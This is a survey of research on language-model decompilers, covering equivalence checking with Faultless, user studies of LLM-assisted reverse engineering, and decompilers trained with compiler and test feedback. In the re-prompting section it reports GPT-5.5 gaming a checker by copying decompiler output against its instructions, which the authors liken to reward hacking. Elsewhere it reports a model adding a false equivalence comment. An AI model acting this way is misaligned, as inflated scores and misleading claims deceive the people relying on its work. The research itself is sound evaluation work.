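Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz trained two small language models, CodeT5 and CodeT5+, to refine Hex-Rays output. Only 8.6% of CodeT5's outputs and 13.1% of CodeT5+'s aligned perfectly with the source, and more than a fifth of the outputs were not valid code.

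These figures understate how often the models were right, because codealign rejects harmless differences. It won't match `x * 2` with `x << 1`, which also doubles `x` by shifting its bits one place to the left. Idioms' output passed the shipped tests on 54.4% of ExeBench functions, but Dramko and colleagues could prove only 33.7% equivalent by this kind of matching, so the true figure should lie between the two.

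### How Faultless compares two functions

*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) replaces operator matching with symbolic execution, which runs each function on symbols that stand for any value. If a function adds 1 to its argument `x` and doubles the result, its output is the expression $2(x+1)$. Faultless then uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether any input makes the two functions' expressions differ. Z3 can prove that `x * 2` and `x << 1` always agree, so the different operators no longer matter.

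At a branch, Faultless executes both sides and merges the results into one conditional expression, such as "1 if $x > 0$, otherwise 2". Following every path separately would be too slow, because the number of paths can double with each branch.

Loops are harder, since the number of iterations may depend on the input. Faultless executes the loop body once, with a new symbol for every variable that the loop changes, and then uses induction. The array-sum function from earlier shows how this works. The original uses `i` and `s` and loops while `i<n`, and the `while` version uses `j` and `t` and loops while `j<k`. One iteration changes the variables as follows:

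$$(i, s) \to (i+1,\; s + a[i]), \qquad (j, t) \to (j+1,\; t + v[j]).$$

The pairs $(i, s)$ and $(j, t)$ both start at $(0, 0)$. The parameters match by position, so $a = v$ and $n = k$. Suppose that $i = j$ and $s = t$ when an iteration starts. Then the conditions `i < n` and `j < k` agree, and the variables are still equal when the iteration ends. So they are equal after every iteration, and the functions return the same total for a list of any length. The proof fails for the faulty version that loops while `i<=n`, because the two conditions disagree when $i = n$.

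This argument works only if each loop in one function corresponds to a loop in the other. If the compiler has unrolled a loop so that each pass handles, for example, four elements, Faultless can't match it with the original.

Faultless requires the two functions to return the same values, leave the same values in global variables and in the memory their arguments point to, and make the same calls with the same arguments under the same conditions. It doesn't look inside the called functions and needs only a consistent one-to-one match between their names, so `hash_get` can stand for `gap_get` throughout. Decompile-Diverge could not build code with such invented names.

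Type definitions are still necessary. Faultless converts each field access into a distance in bytes from the start of the structure, so it can detect a misplaced field. It reaches a verdict in under a second for 90.1% of the RealType functions.

### Evaluation and validation

Faultless can compare a learned decompiler's output with two references. For evaluation, it uses the original source code, which researchers have but analysts usually don't. For validation, it uses a traditional decompiler's output for the same binary. This lets an analyst validate a learned decompiler's version of an unknown function, but the proof can be trusted only as far as the traditional decompiler's output can.

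Traditional decompilers make mistakes too, though Hex-Rays tends to make predictable ones. A reverse engineer quoted in Dramko and colleagues' taxonomy said that Hex-Rays "is only wrong in specific ways". The taxonomy also compares the output of four tools on 25 functions. The number of expressions that did not mean the same as the original was 2 for Ghidra, 9 for Hex-Rays, 28 for RetDec and 52 for angr. Hex-Rays also often returns a value from a function that originally returned nothing, which happened 11 times in this sample and never with Ghidra.

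A strict comparison would reject a perfect decompilation because of such quirks. Faultless therefore has options to ignore the return value when only one function has one, ignore extra arguments, and treat a structure passed as an argument as a series of separate values. It also usually treats integers as mathematical integers with no maximum size, because traditional decompilers often get variable sizes wrong. This hides overflow errors, such as the one that LLM4Decompile's version of `decode6` makes on huge grids.

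Faultless also ignores the order of calls, so it accepts a function that prints "b" then "a" in place of one that prints "a" then "b". It doesn't analyze the code of the called functions, so it can't determine when the order matters.

### How reliable the verdicts are

To measure completeness, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz compared original source code with Hex-Rays output for the same functions. These pairs should be equivalent unless Hex-Rays made an error. They used RealType functions and excluded those with features that Faultless doesn't support, such as `goto` statements and unions. For unoptimised code, 1,565 of 2,229 functions remained.

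Faultless proved 51.4% of the unoptimised pairs equivalent and between 43.1% and 45.1% of the optimised ones. It crashed on 17% to 21% and failed to find a proof for the rest. Codealign proved at most 7.0% equivalent.

The researchers examined 30 of the rejected pairs by hand. Seventeen had been rejected for mundane reasons, such as bugs in Faultless or errors in the dataset, and nine because of more basic limits of the method. In one function, for example, the source passes the text "aby" and the Hex-Rays version passes the integer 7955041, which is made up of the same four bytes. Faultless treats the text as four values and the integer as one, so it rejects the pair.

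In the other four cases, Hex-Rays was wrong and Faultless correctly rejected the pair. If this sample is typical, Hex-Rays made a real error in about 4% to 5% of all pairs, although four cases are too few for a precise estimate. That rate is close to the 4% of compiled Hex-Rays functions that diverged when Liu and colleagues fuzzed code from GitHub.

To measure soundness, they ran Faultless on Idioms' decompilations of 881 ExeBench functions and compared its verdicts with the shipped tests.

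| | Proved equivalent | Not proved | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 525 | 81 | 168 |
| Tests fail | 6 | 70 | 31 |

Excluding crashes, Faultless agreed with the tests on 87.2% of functions, compared with 53.9% for codealign. Six functions that Faultless judged equivalent failed a test. One failed because the test was wrong, and the other five were errors by Faultless.

Four of the five errors involved a known gap in how Faultless handles memory that a loop changes through a moving pointer. Because of this gap, it accepts a function that sets every value in a linked list to 1 as equivalent to one that sets every value to 0. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz say the gap can be fixed.

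Faultless's five errors are under 1% of all its verdicts, but only 75 of these functions were wrong according to the tests, so it accepted about one wrong function in fifteen. This rate may be higher on code from real projects, which uses more structures and linked lists than ExeBench does.

A proof from Faultless is strong evidence that a function is correct, since only five of the 531 functions it accepted failed their tests. A rejection is much weaker evidence of an error, because 81 of the 151 functions it rejected had passed their tests. Some of the 81 probably contain errors that the tests missed. Fuzzing found such errors in about 5% of passing code, and at that rate about 30 of the roughly 600 functions here that passed and got a verdict would be wrong.

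### GPT-5.5 on real code

Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz then used Faultless to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave it Hex-Rays output for the RealType functions and asked for code like the original source, with type definitions. The table shows the share of outputs that Faultless proved equivalent to each reference, excluding crashes.

| Optimisation | Input and instructions | Evaluation (%) | Validation (%) |
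|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | Function alone | 56.5 | 78.6 |
| O0 | With neighbouring functions | 55.9 | 73.5 |
| O0 | The same, with re-prompting | 58.2 | 92.1 |
| O2 | Function alone | 46.2 | 74.1 |
| O2 | With neighbouring functions | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| O2 | The same, told to keep the loops | 48.3 | 78.1 |
| O2 | The same, with re-prompting | 48.0 | 92.4 |

Without re-prompting, validation accuracy on unoptimised code was between 73% and 79%. The researchers say that most of the rejections they examined were failures of Faultless and that the code was correct, but they don't give a count. If more than half of the rejected outputs were correct, GPT-5.5 was right on at least 87% to 89% of these functions. For comparison, when GLM-5.2 refined Hex-Rays output, fuzzing found that it introduced or kept an error in 10% of the functions that compiled. GPT-5.5 is clearly far more reliable than the specialised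 models of 2024, though the functions and the methods of checking differ.

Adding the neighbouring functions had helped Idioms recover types but gave GPT-5.5 no clear benefit. GPT-5.5 often worked around missing information. When it could not identify some of a structure's fields, it inserted padding of the right size so that the fields it did use stayed at the correct offsets.

Validation scores were higher than evaluation scores because GPT-5.5's code kept much of the structure of the Hex-Rays output. Compilers sometimes inline a small function, copying its body into the function that calls it. To match the source, a decompiler has to recognise the copied code and turn it back into a call, but to match Hex-Rays it can leave the code where it is.

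In the experiment on pairs of source code and Hex-Rays output, Faultless proved 805 of the 1,300 unoptimised pairs equivalent (62%), excluding crashes. A perfect decompiler that returned the original source would have scored about 62% on validation, well below GPT-5.5's score. A higher validation score doesn't always mean a better decompilation, because staying close to the Hex-Rays output also raises the score.

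### A missing call

One of the RealType functions, `hash_find`, comes from the same hash table as the Idioms example. It finds the position of an item and then calls `gap_get` to fetch it. In the Hex-Rays output, the helper functions have become `func4` and `func1`:

```c
__int64 func5(__int64 a1, __int64 a2) {
    __int64 result;
    int v3;
    v3 = func4(a1, a2);
    if (v3 == -1)
        result = 0LL;
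    else
        result = func1(*(_QWORD *)(a1 + 8), v3);
    return result;
}
```

GPT-5.5's first version was much easier to read:

```c
void *hash_table_lookup(struct hash_table *table, void *key) {
    int index;
    index = hash_table_find_index(table, key);
    if (index == -1)
        return 0;
    return table->entries[index];
}
```

The decompiler replaced the call to `func1` with a plain array lookup. The two aren't equivalent, because the function being called, `gap_get`, also performs some checks. The replacement looks reasonable because fetching an item from a position in a table is usually just an array lookup.

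Faultless matched `hash_table_find_index` with `func4` because both receive the function's two arguments in the same order. It found no match for `func1` and reported that a call was missing. GPT-5.5 then restored the call by changing the last line to `return hash_table_get_entry(table->entries, index);`, and Faultless accepted the result. The new version is as readable as the old one.

### What re-prompting does to readability

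Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz repeated this across the dataset. Whenever Faultless rejected an output, they sent GPT-5.5 the reason and asked again, up to three times. Validation accuracy rose from 73.5% to 92.1% on unoptimised code and from 78.1% to 92.4% at O2.

Not all of this gain came from corrected errors. GPT-5.5 often responded to a rejection by copying more of the Hex-Rays output. For example, it changed `root->left` back into `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`, and it sometimes replaced its own names with the generic ones. In extreme cases, the new version was almost identical to the Hex-Rays output. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task the score is supposed to measure. They were surprised that a single rejection could make GPT-5.5 ignore its instruction to write code like the source.

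The evaluation scores also suggest that GPT-5.5 corrected few errors, since they rose by only 2.3 points on unoptimised code and fell slightly at O2. If it had fixed many, more of its outputs should have matched the original source. Evaluation misses some corrections, because Faultless can't prove every correct output equivalent to the source, but validation scores rose far more, by 14 to 19 points. This gap also fits the researchers' view that most of the rejected code was already correct. Re-prompting on correct code could only make it less readable.

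A program that returned the Hex-Rays output unchanged would score close to 100% on validation, but its code would be no more readable and no use to anyone who already had Hex-Rays. Faultless doesn't attempt to assess code quality, so Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz recommend combining it with measures that do.

An analyst could avoid the problem by not re-prompting and reading GPT-5.5's first version wherever Faultless proves it equivalent and the Hex-Rays output everywhere else. Among unoptimised functions on which Faultless doesn't crash, that would give them readable code with a proof for about three in four. For some of the rest, they would read Hex-Rays output even though GPT-5.5's version was correct.

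## Experiments with people who reverse-engineer with language models

Few analysts have a tool like Faultless, so most judge a decompiled function by reading it. An error in fluent code does harm only if the reader believes it, and testing the code can't measure how often readers do.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how people use language models to reverse-engineer software, that is, to work out what a program does without its source code. In their initial survey of 153 practitioners, 32% said they used language models often or always for this work, and 59% mainly gave the models decompiled code. Many complained of incorrect or misleading answers that wasted their time. The researchers then ran an experiment with 24 self-described novices, who averaged two years of experience, and 24 self-described experts, who averaged six.

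### Two programs, one with a model and one without

Each participant analysed two programs in IDA Pro, which shows the Hex-Rays decompiler's output. They could use language models for only one of the two, chosen at random. They could pick GPT-4o (the default), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro. By right-clicking on a function, they could ask the model to summarise it, name it, name its variables, identify a known algorithm, explain a library function or look for vulnerabilities. They could also type questions into a chat window. The models added names and comments, but the logic on the screen always came from Hex-Rays.

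The researchers wrote both programs for the study, each with 26 functions. Participants had to explain how an attacker could read a secret file. One program is a server that compresses and encrypts its messages, and the attacker has to guess an encryption key that depends on the current time. The other is an encrypted file manager. A flaw in its `show` command reveals a hash, or fingerprint, of the administrator's key. That key depends on only two bytes, so the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

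Participants could not run the programs or use a debugger, so they could check a model's answer only by reading the code.

Two researchers scored each written explanation from 0 to 8, with seven points for specific facts and one for a full solution. The main measure is the understanding rate, which is the score divided by the minutes spent. It rewards speed heavily, since someone who earns four points in 30 minutes has twice the rate of someone who earns six in 90.

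| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' understanding rate (points per minute) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Names, types and comments added, novices | 41 | 67 |
| Names, types and comments added, experts | 54 | 84 |
| Write-ups with a misunderstanding | 10 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Write-ups that describe something nonexistent | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

### Where the models helped

In the study by Basque and colleagues, novices' understanding rate rose by 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' small gain was not statistically significant.

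Part of the novices' gain may come from how the tasks were scored. Three of the eight points for the server were for naming its standard algorithms (Base64 encoding, run-length compression and a cipher called TEA), and two of the eight for the file manager were for naming AES and a hash function. The models were best at recognising standard algorithms. One novice was amazed that a model identified the Base64 and TEA functions almost instantly.

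When a function implemented a known algorithm, the models named it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Basque and colleagues call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, perhaps a typo for 0.04. On the other 37 functions, which were ordinary code, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Experts with a language model finished four functions that implement standard algorithms about two and a half times as fast as experts without one. But on two functions with custom logic, they were at least 314% slower by the paper's figures, and they returned to one of these, a request handler, up to 14 times more often. Basque and colleagues conclude that experts moved their effort to the harder code and saved no time overall.

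People with a model also added more names, types and comments to the code. The averages in the table show increases of 56% for experts and 63% for novices, below the "at least 66%" in the paper's abstract. The extra labels did not clearly help. Participants who added more labels by hand tended to score higher, but the number of labels taken directly from a model had no significant relationship with the score.

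Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function helps people understand it because they have to commit to a guess about what it does. The experiment doesn't test this, since people who already understand a function also find it easier to name. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers some indirect support from ordinary programming. Participants found 88.5% of planted changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Part of the advantage of self-written code is memory, though.

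### Errors in the write-ups

If fluent model output regularly misled people, write-ups produced with a model should contain misunderstandings more often than those produced without one. Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 10 of the 48 write-ups produced with a model and in 10 of the 48 produced without. This is evidence against a large effect, but with samples this small, the true rates could still differ by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

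The kinds of error did differ. Three participants, all using a model, described a buffer overflow (a bug in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory) that the server did not have. In each case the model had suggested it when the participant asked for vulnerabilities, and the participant spent at least 231% more time than average on the function concerned. Liu and colleagues found the opposite error in learned decompilers, some of which removed real vulnerabilities from the code.

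Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. If models made no difference, all three errors would fall in the same group about a quarter of the time. But these errors clearly came from the models, because the participants were repeating the models' suggestions. An analyst with a debugger could have sent the server an oversized message to see whether it crashed.

Participants who used the vulnerability search more tended to score lower. The search may have misled them, or they may have turned to it because they were already stuck. Several distrusted it, and one expert noted that a model had reported a nonexistent use-after-free bug, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

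Basque and colleagues describe hallucinations as infrequent, but apart from checking function names, they counted errors in what the participants wrote, not in the models' 1,517 responses. Wrong answers that participants noticed and ignored would not be counted, so the study can't show what share of the models' errors people caught.

### How the best participants used the models

To see which habits helped, Basque and colleagues ranked participants by their understanding rate on the program where they had a model, then compared the top ten with the bottom ten. The top ten were five novices and five experts, and the bottom ten were nine novices and one expert. The two groups made similar numbers of requests overall, averaging 29 for the top ten and 37 for the bottom ten, but used them differently.

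The top ten participants averaged 1.7 requests per function, and the bottom ten averaged 3.4. On functions longer than the median of 31 lines, the top ten also made about half as many requests as the bottom ten. Only 11 participants finished all their requests about a function the first time they opened it, and nine of them were in the top ten.

These are correlations, and the cause could run in the other direction. Somebody who is confused by a function will return to it and ask about it again, which somebody who understands it immediately has no reason to do. The researchers did not assign participants to different strategies, so the results can't show that asking less would have helped the bottom ten.

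The most common productive sequence, which occurred 154 times, was asking the model for a summary and then renaming the function by hand. It was associated with a higher understanding rate, as were asking for variable names and then renaming the function, and asking for a summary and then correcting the function's types. All three end with the participant making a decision about the code. Adding names or comments before asking the model showed no benefit, although some participants believed it helped.

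People who regularly used language models for reverse engineering were more cautious with them, making about 20 requests per program compared with 35 for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their understanding of the programs. One expert admitted going too fast with the model's help and said that "sometimes it caused me to miss important details".

The study covers only two small programs, without the obfuscation common in malware. It used models from 2024, and the later checks of GPT-5.5 suggest that current models make far fewer mistakes with decompiled code. It is an open question whether readers are less likely to notice mistakes when they are rarer.

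### Names that point the wrong way

In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, participants chose when to ask for help. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a refinement system, in which the machine's guesses are already part of the code. They used DIRTY, a neural network that replaces Hex-Rays' generic variable names and types with predicted ones without changing the logic. The 40 participants, including 30 students and 9 professionals, all had some reverse-engineering experience.

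Each participant read four functions of at most 50 lines from open-source projects. For each function, they were randomly shown either plain Hex-Rays output or the version with DIRTY's names. They then answered two questions with definite answers, such as the value of a variable at a certain line.

DIRTY's names made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. People who saw them took 26 seconds longer per question on average, but this could be chance. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise, with the odds of a correct answer between about 40% lower and 45% higher. The study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

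On one question the names clearly misled people. The function `postorder` visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each one. Participants had to match its three arguments to their purposes: the tree, the function to call, and some extra information to pass along. Here is the relevant part of DIRTY's version:

```c
__int64 postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp) {
    // ...
    ret = (e)(cmp, t);
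```

The last line calls `e` and passes `cmp` to it, but `cmp` looks like the function to call because its name and type suggest a comparison function. DIRTY had found plausible names and put two of them on the wrong arguments. Nearly half of the people who saw DIRTY's version answered incorrectly, while almost everyone who saw the plain Hex-Rays version answered correctly (p = 0.011). The Hex-Rays version calls the arguments `a1`, `a2` and `a3`, and its ugly declaration of `a2` shows that `a2` is a function. This was one of eight questions, and the result would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for testing all eight.

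Participants also explained how they reached their answers. Those who answered correctly had generally looked at how the code used each variable, and some noticed that the usage contradicted the types. Those who were wrong had mostly relied on the names, which one of them called "very descriptive". Across all the questions, people who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types higher than people who answered correctly. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) describes a similar reaction to code with deliberately misleading names. Plausible names led to quick, wrong answers, and people needed much longer to notice and correct the mistake.

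DIRTY did help on some functions. It improved participants' accuracy on one that joins two file paths, probably because it correctly named one argument `str`. On another, which copies and optionally negates a number, participants given DIRTY's version were faster and more accurate, but they often complained that the types hindered them. Overall, participants preferred DIRTY's variable names to those of Hex-Rays. So their opinions of DIRTY's output did not reliably indicate whether it helped them.

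Yang and colleagues also checked how people's performance correlated with several scores of the similarity between DIRTY's names and the original ones. Higher similarity mostly went with slower answers, and by some measures with less accurate ones. But the experiment had only four functions, so each score had only four values. If the harder functions happened to have names closer to the originals, that alone would produce the correlation.

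The people who noticed DIRTY's mistake did so by comparing the names with the code, which was correct. This wouldn't work on the output of LLM4Decompile or SK2Decompile, which generate the names and the logic together. SK2Decompile's version of `decode6` is internally consistent, and a careful reader would correctly conclude that its code places some cells outside the grid. To discover that the original doesn't, the reader would have to check the assembly or a traditional decompiler's output. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group SK2Decompile's version and another group Ghidra's, then asking both where the original program puts cell 100 of a 16-by-8 grid.

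### Smaller experiments, ratings and model judges

In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) tested whether model-written comments helped 43 cybersecurity students work out the purpose of a small malware sample within three hours. The malware plants squirrel-related material on a victim's computer in a fictional country where such material is illegal. The solve rate was 53% with comments from REx86, a model trained on assembly, 31% with comments from the same model before that training, and 33% with no comments.

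The difference between the two models was not significant (p = 0.19), and the percentages don't fit the reported group sizes of 16 and 18, though they would fit 8 of 15 and 5 of 16. Students reported that REx86 helped them more with individual lines of assembly, and this difference was significant (p = 0.03). The untrained model's comments seem to have been no better than having no comments.

*StackSight* (2024) had a more positive result. It uses language models to decompile WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run. Fifteen engineering graduate students and developers answered questions about what the decompiled functions did, and their share of correct answers was at least 20% higher with StackSight than with the baseline. Only two or three people answered each question, so one person's answer could change a question's score by a third or more.

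Other user studies collected opinions. *FidelityGPT* (2025) asked 15 people to rate decompiled code before and after a model repaired it, and *WaDec* (2024) asked 20 people to compare the readability and accuracy of its output with Ghidra's. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people voted on which version was easiest to understand and which best preserved the original's behaviour. The paper's new system received the most votes, and the least experienced group benefited most. But the DIRTY experiment showed that people can prefer code that doesn't help them answer questions, so votes are weak evidence of understanding.

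Many benchmarks replace the human reader with a language model, as Gao and colleagues did for their understandability scores. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tested how such a judge responds when the model refining the code has less information. The researchers destroyed the dataflow, the way values pass from one operation to the next, and had a language model refine the code as usual. The improvement in names changed by only 0.001, and the judge's readability scores stayed close to the maximum. A reader could not tell from the code's readability that the dataflow had been destroyed.

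The same developer made the judge and one of the models it scored. The judge's ratings differed from those of the study's only human rater, a volunteer with no reverse-engineering experience. The researchers say a panel of experienced people would be the proper test, but they did not run one.

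## Training and repairing decompilers with feedback from compilers and tests

Likelihood training never checks what a decompiled program does. If this causes the errors, training on feedback about behaviour should produce programs that behave like the original more often, including on inputs the tests don't cover. If only the scores on the supplied tests improve, the tests have merely replaced the source text as a proxy for correct behaviour. Some researchers use this feedback in training, while others use it only to choose among a model's outputs or to repair them.

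### SK2Decompile: a reward for compiling

*SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides decompilation between two models. The structure model turns Hex-Rays output into C with placeholder names such as `func1`, `var2` and `field3`, keeping only names that the input already contains, such as `memcpy`. The naming model then replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. Both start from the 6.7-billion-parameter LLM4Decompile and train on about five million functions with the usual next-token loss.

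A round of reinforcement learning on 50,000 functions follows. The model writes several versions of a function, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the better versions more likely. For the structure model the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output does not compile,} \\ 1 + \dfrac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} & \text{if it compiles,} \end{cases}$$

where $G$ is the set of placeholders in the output and $S$ the set in the original source after the same renaming. The compiler also receives the original's type definitions. The naming model's reward is the similarity between its output and the source, as a separate language model measures it.

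The reward is calculated without running the function, so correct and faulty code can get the same reward. Tan, Li and colleagues considered unit tests but judged them too complex and costly to create for real programs. The `decode6` function from the fuzzing experiments is an example. With placeholders, the original has ten names, one for the function and nine for variables. SK2Decompile's faulty version has nine, all in the original, so its reward would be 1 + 9/10 = 1.9 out of 2. A correct version that also left out the variable `w`, but kept the constant 6 separate from `D`, would have the same nine placeholders and get the same reward. An empty function with the right parameters would get 1.6.

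Test scores rose all the same. The table gives the share of functions that passed their shipped tests, averaged over four optimisation levels.

| Version | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, straight to source code | 54.9 | 47.5 |
| Structure model, next-token loss only | 62.6 | 47.3 |
| Structure model, after the reward | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Both models, next-token loss only | 63.8 | 52.8 |
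| Both models, after their rewards | 69.0 | 59.6 |

The reward added 6 to 10 points to the structure model's score. A function that doesn't compile can't pass a test, so much of the gain may come from making code compile when its logic was already right. Recompilability isn't among the paper's main measures, so we can't tell from the results. Splitting the task in two also added 5 to 9 points without any change to the loss.

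In fuzz tests, a fifth of the GitHub functions that the finished model decompiled into compilable code behaved differently from the originals. Nobody fuzzed the model's output from before reinforcement learning, so the reward's effect on that rate is unknown.

### D-LiFT: accuracy first, then readability

*D-LiFT* (Zou, Cai and colleagues, 2025; presented at a security conference in February 2026) introduces a reward that checks decompiled code against the original binary. The paper opens with an error by a small OpenAI model that was tidying Ghidra's output. The code compared an error number with `0x16`, which is hexadecimal for 22 and means "invalid argument". The model replaced it with `EBUSY`, whose value is 16 in decimal.

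Their reward, D-Score, works in stages:

- An output that doesn't compile gets −3, even after a tool has tried to add missing headers and declarations.
- An output that compiles but can return a different value from the binary gets −2. Symbolic execution, the technique behind Faultless, makes the comparison.
- An output that can make a different number of calls to external functions gets −1.5.
- Any other output gets a readability score between −1 and 1, relative to Ghidra's version.

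A readable function that fails the check therefore can't outscore one that passes. But the check can miss errors. It assumes that every external call returns the same value, normally 0, so it may never examine a branch that depends on another value. It also covers return values and calls but apparently not what a function writes to memory. When Zou and colleagues reviewed 100 of its results by hand, about 95% were right.

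They trained three small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 300 functions from standard Linux command-line tools. Ghidra had decompiled all 300 correctly, so the models' job was to improve readability without breaking anything. Before training, the three models broke 44% of such functions on average. (LLM4Decompile-End broke 93%, but it had learned to read assembly, not Ghidra's output.)

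On 725 other functions that Ghidra had got right, the trained models corrected 339 compilation errors made by their untrained versions and introduced 56 new ones. They also corrected 73 behavioural errors and introduced 13. The trained models' best outputs improved on Ghidra's for 85% of these functions, up from 70% before training. This is some evidence that the objective matters, because the gains hold on new functions and the judge covers far more inputs than a few tests would. But D-Score was used both as the reward and to measure the results, so errors it can't detect would not appear in these figures.

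One of the corrected errors was in a function that returns the error code −22, which Ghidra prints as `0xffffffea`. Before training, the model wrote −65538 and added a comment claiming the two were equivalent. After training, it kept Ghidra's constant.

The best of six models' outputs improved on only 44 of the 548 functions that Ghidra got wrong. Zou and colleagues inspected 25 improved functions and found that in each one the model had replaced an awkward 16-byte type with an array, which removed a compilation error but sometimes altered the behaviour. This raises the D-Score from −3 to −2, but it may be worse for an analyst, who would see a compiler error but not a wrong return value.

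When an analyst uses D-LiFT, it scores the outputs of Ghidra, the untrained model and the trained model, and returns the best one. This improves 68.2% of the functions that Ghidra had already decompiled correctly, not 68.2% of all functions as the abstract claims.

### AutoDecompiler: a reward for passing tests

*AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs the decompiled code during training. The model has up to three attempts at each function, and after each failure it receives the compiler's errors, a crash report or the failed test cases. In one example, a function should return 3, 5, 7 for the input 3, but a model's first version returned 3, 7, 9. The model corrected the formula after receiving that result.

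The reward for each attempt is

$$r = 0.5\,R_C + 1.0\,R_{\text{exe}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{syn}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{sem}}.$$

$R_C$ is 1 if the output is a C function and −1 if not. $R_{\text{exe}}$ is −1 if the code doesn't compile, −0.6 if it crashes or hangs, −0.3 if it gives a wrong answer and 1 if it passes every test. The other two terms measure how much of the original's syntax tree and data flow the output reproduces. Resemblance to the source still accounts for up to a quarter of the maximum reward, and a wrong answer is again penalised less than a compilation error. A further term penalises attempts that are worse than an earlier one.

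The table compares models that had only supervised training on source code with the same models after reinforcement learning. All read Hex-Rays output and had three attempts.

| Parameters | HumanEval: before (%) | HumanEval: after (%) | MBPP: before (%) | MBPP: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 63.9 | 91.7 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 72.8 | 94.1 | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| 30 billion | 77.1 | 98.7 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

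Scores rose by 21 to 28 points on HumanEval but by only 3 to 5 on MBPP. The two benchmarks are similar, so a model that had learned to preserve behaviour should improve by similar amounts on both. Liu, Sun and colleagues chose the reward weights by testing on HumanEval, which could have inflated the score there, though probably not by 20 points.

Another possible explanation for the HumanEval gain is that the two models were scored on different numbers of functions. On code compiled at O2, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 95.05% after reinforcement learning, while the supervised model scored 67.36%. HumanEval has 164 functions, but the only fractions with a total of 164 or less that round to these scores are 96 out of 101 and 97 out of 144. The two models therefore seem to have solved almost the same number of functions, with most of the 28-point gap coming from the different totals.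 Optimisation can remove some functions from a test set, but it should remove the same ones for both models. The percentages don't show which functions were left out or why, but the apparent difference in totals makes the HumanEval gain weak evidence that reinforcement learning helped.

It is also unclear whether the failing cases that the model sees during its three attempts come from the benchmark's own tests. If they do, the final score partly measures how well the model fits those tests.

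Removing $R_{\text{exe}}$, the reward term based on running the code, lowered the smallest model's HumanEval score by 11 points when it read assembly. Removing the data-flow term, which only measures resemblance to the source, lowered it by 12, so the experiment doesn't show that running the code was decisive. The models also do worse with unfamiliar tools. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 94% to 65% when the researchers compiled with Clang instead of GCC, and to 51% when they used Ghidra instead of Hex-Rays.

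Fuzzing can't yet show how reinforcement learning affects a decompiler's divergence rate, because few of AutoDecompiler's functions compiled in the Decompile-Diverge experiments. A direct test would supply the missing definitions, fuzz the supervised and reinforcement-trained versions of one model on the same functions, and compare their divergence rates.

### Decaf: many samples and a better choice

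For Decaf, Shypula and colleagues kept the next-token loss and further trained a 22-billion-parameter version of LLM4Decompile to write each function along with the declarations it needs. They then drew 32 samples per function, discarded those that didn't compile, and compared the machine code of the rest with the original.

They tried two ways of choosing a sample. One picks the sample whose recompiled code has the fewest byte differences from the original. The other uses a reranker, a second language model trained on more than a million pairs of compiled functions to predict whether two pieces of machine code behave alike, with labels obtained by running the code. If any sample recompiles to exactly the original bytes, the reranking method picks that one.

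The results below are for ExeBench functions compiled at O2, with the names removed from the binary.

| Method | Passed tests (%) | Identical bytes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 59.1 | 38.0 |
| 32 samples, highest probability | 64.2 | 40.3 |
| 32 samples, fewest byte differences | 81.1 | 70.9 |
| 32 samples, reranker | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| 32 samples, perfect choice | 88.3 | 70.9 |
| Ghidra with declarations added | 80.3 | 40.8 |

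Decaf improved from 59.1% to 83.9%. The 26.0% that the abstract gives for comparison is Idioms' score. Decaf's method also raised the original LLM4Decompile from 24.0% to 73.5%, with no further training of the decompiler.

Training on the next-token loss had therefore already enabled these models to write correct versions of most functions, but they could not reliably identify which versions were correct. Selecting outputs by the models' own probabilities added only 5 points, while selecting them by comparing machine code added 22 to 25. This weakens the argument that the text objective prevents a model from learning what code does, but supports the narrower claim that the objective gives wrong programs too much probability.

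Reranking didn't sacrifice resemblance either. The chosen versions were slightly closer to the source text than single samples were.

The last row of the table supports the earlier explanation of Ghidra's low benchmark scores. Ghidra's output passed for 34.2% of the same functions without declarations, and for 80.3% with a tool that exports the missing types, functions and global variables. The higher figure is less than 4 points behind the best learned system, though Decaf's output is much easier to read than Ghidra's.

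### Matching the original bytes

*Echo* (2026) defines matching decompilation as recovering source code that compiles to exactly the target binary. Shypula and colleagues note that people who reconstruct the lost source code of old video games have long pursued this goal. Identical instructions do the same thing on every input, so a match establishes equivalence without tests, fuzzing or a solver.

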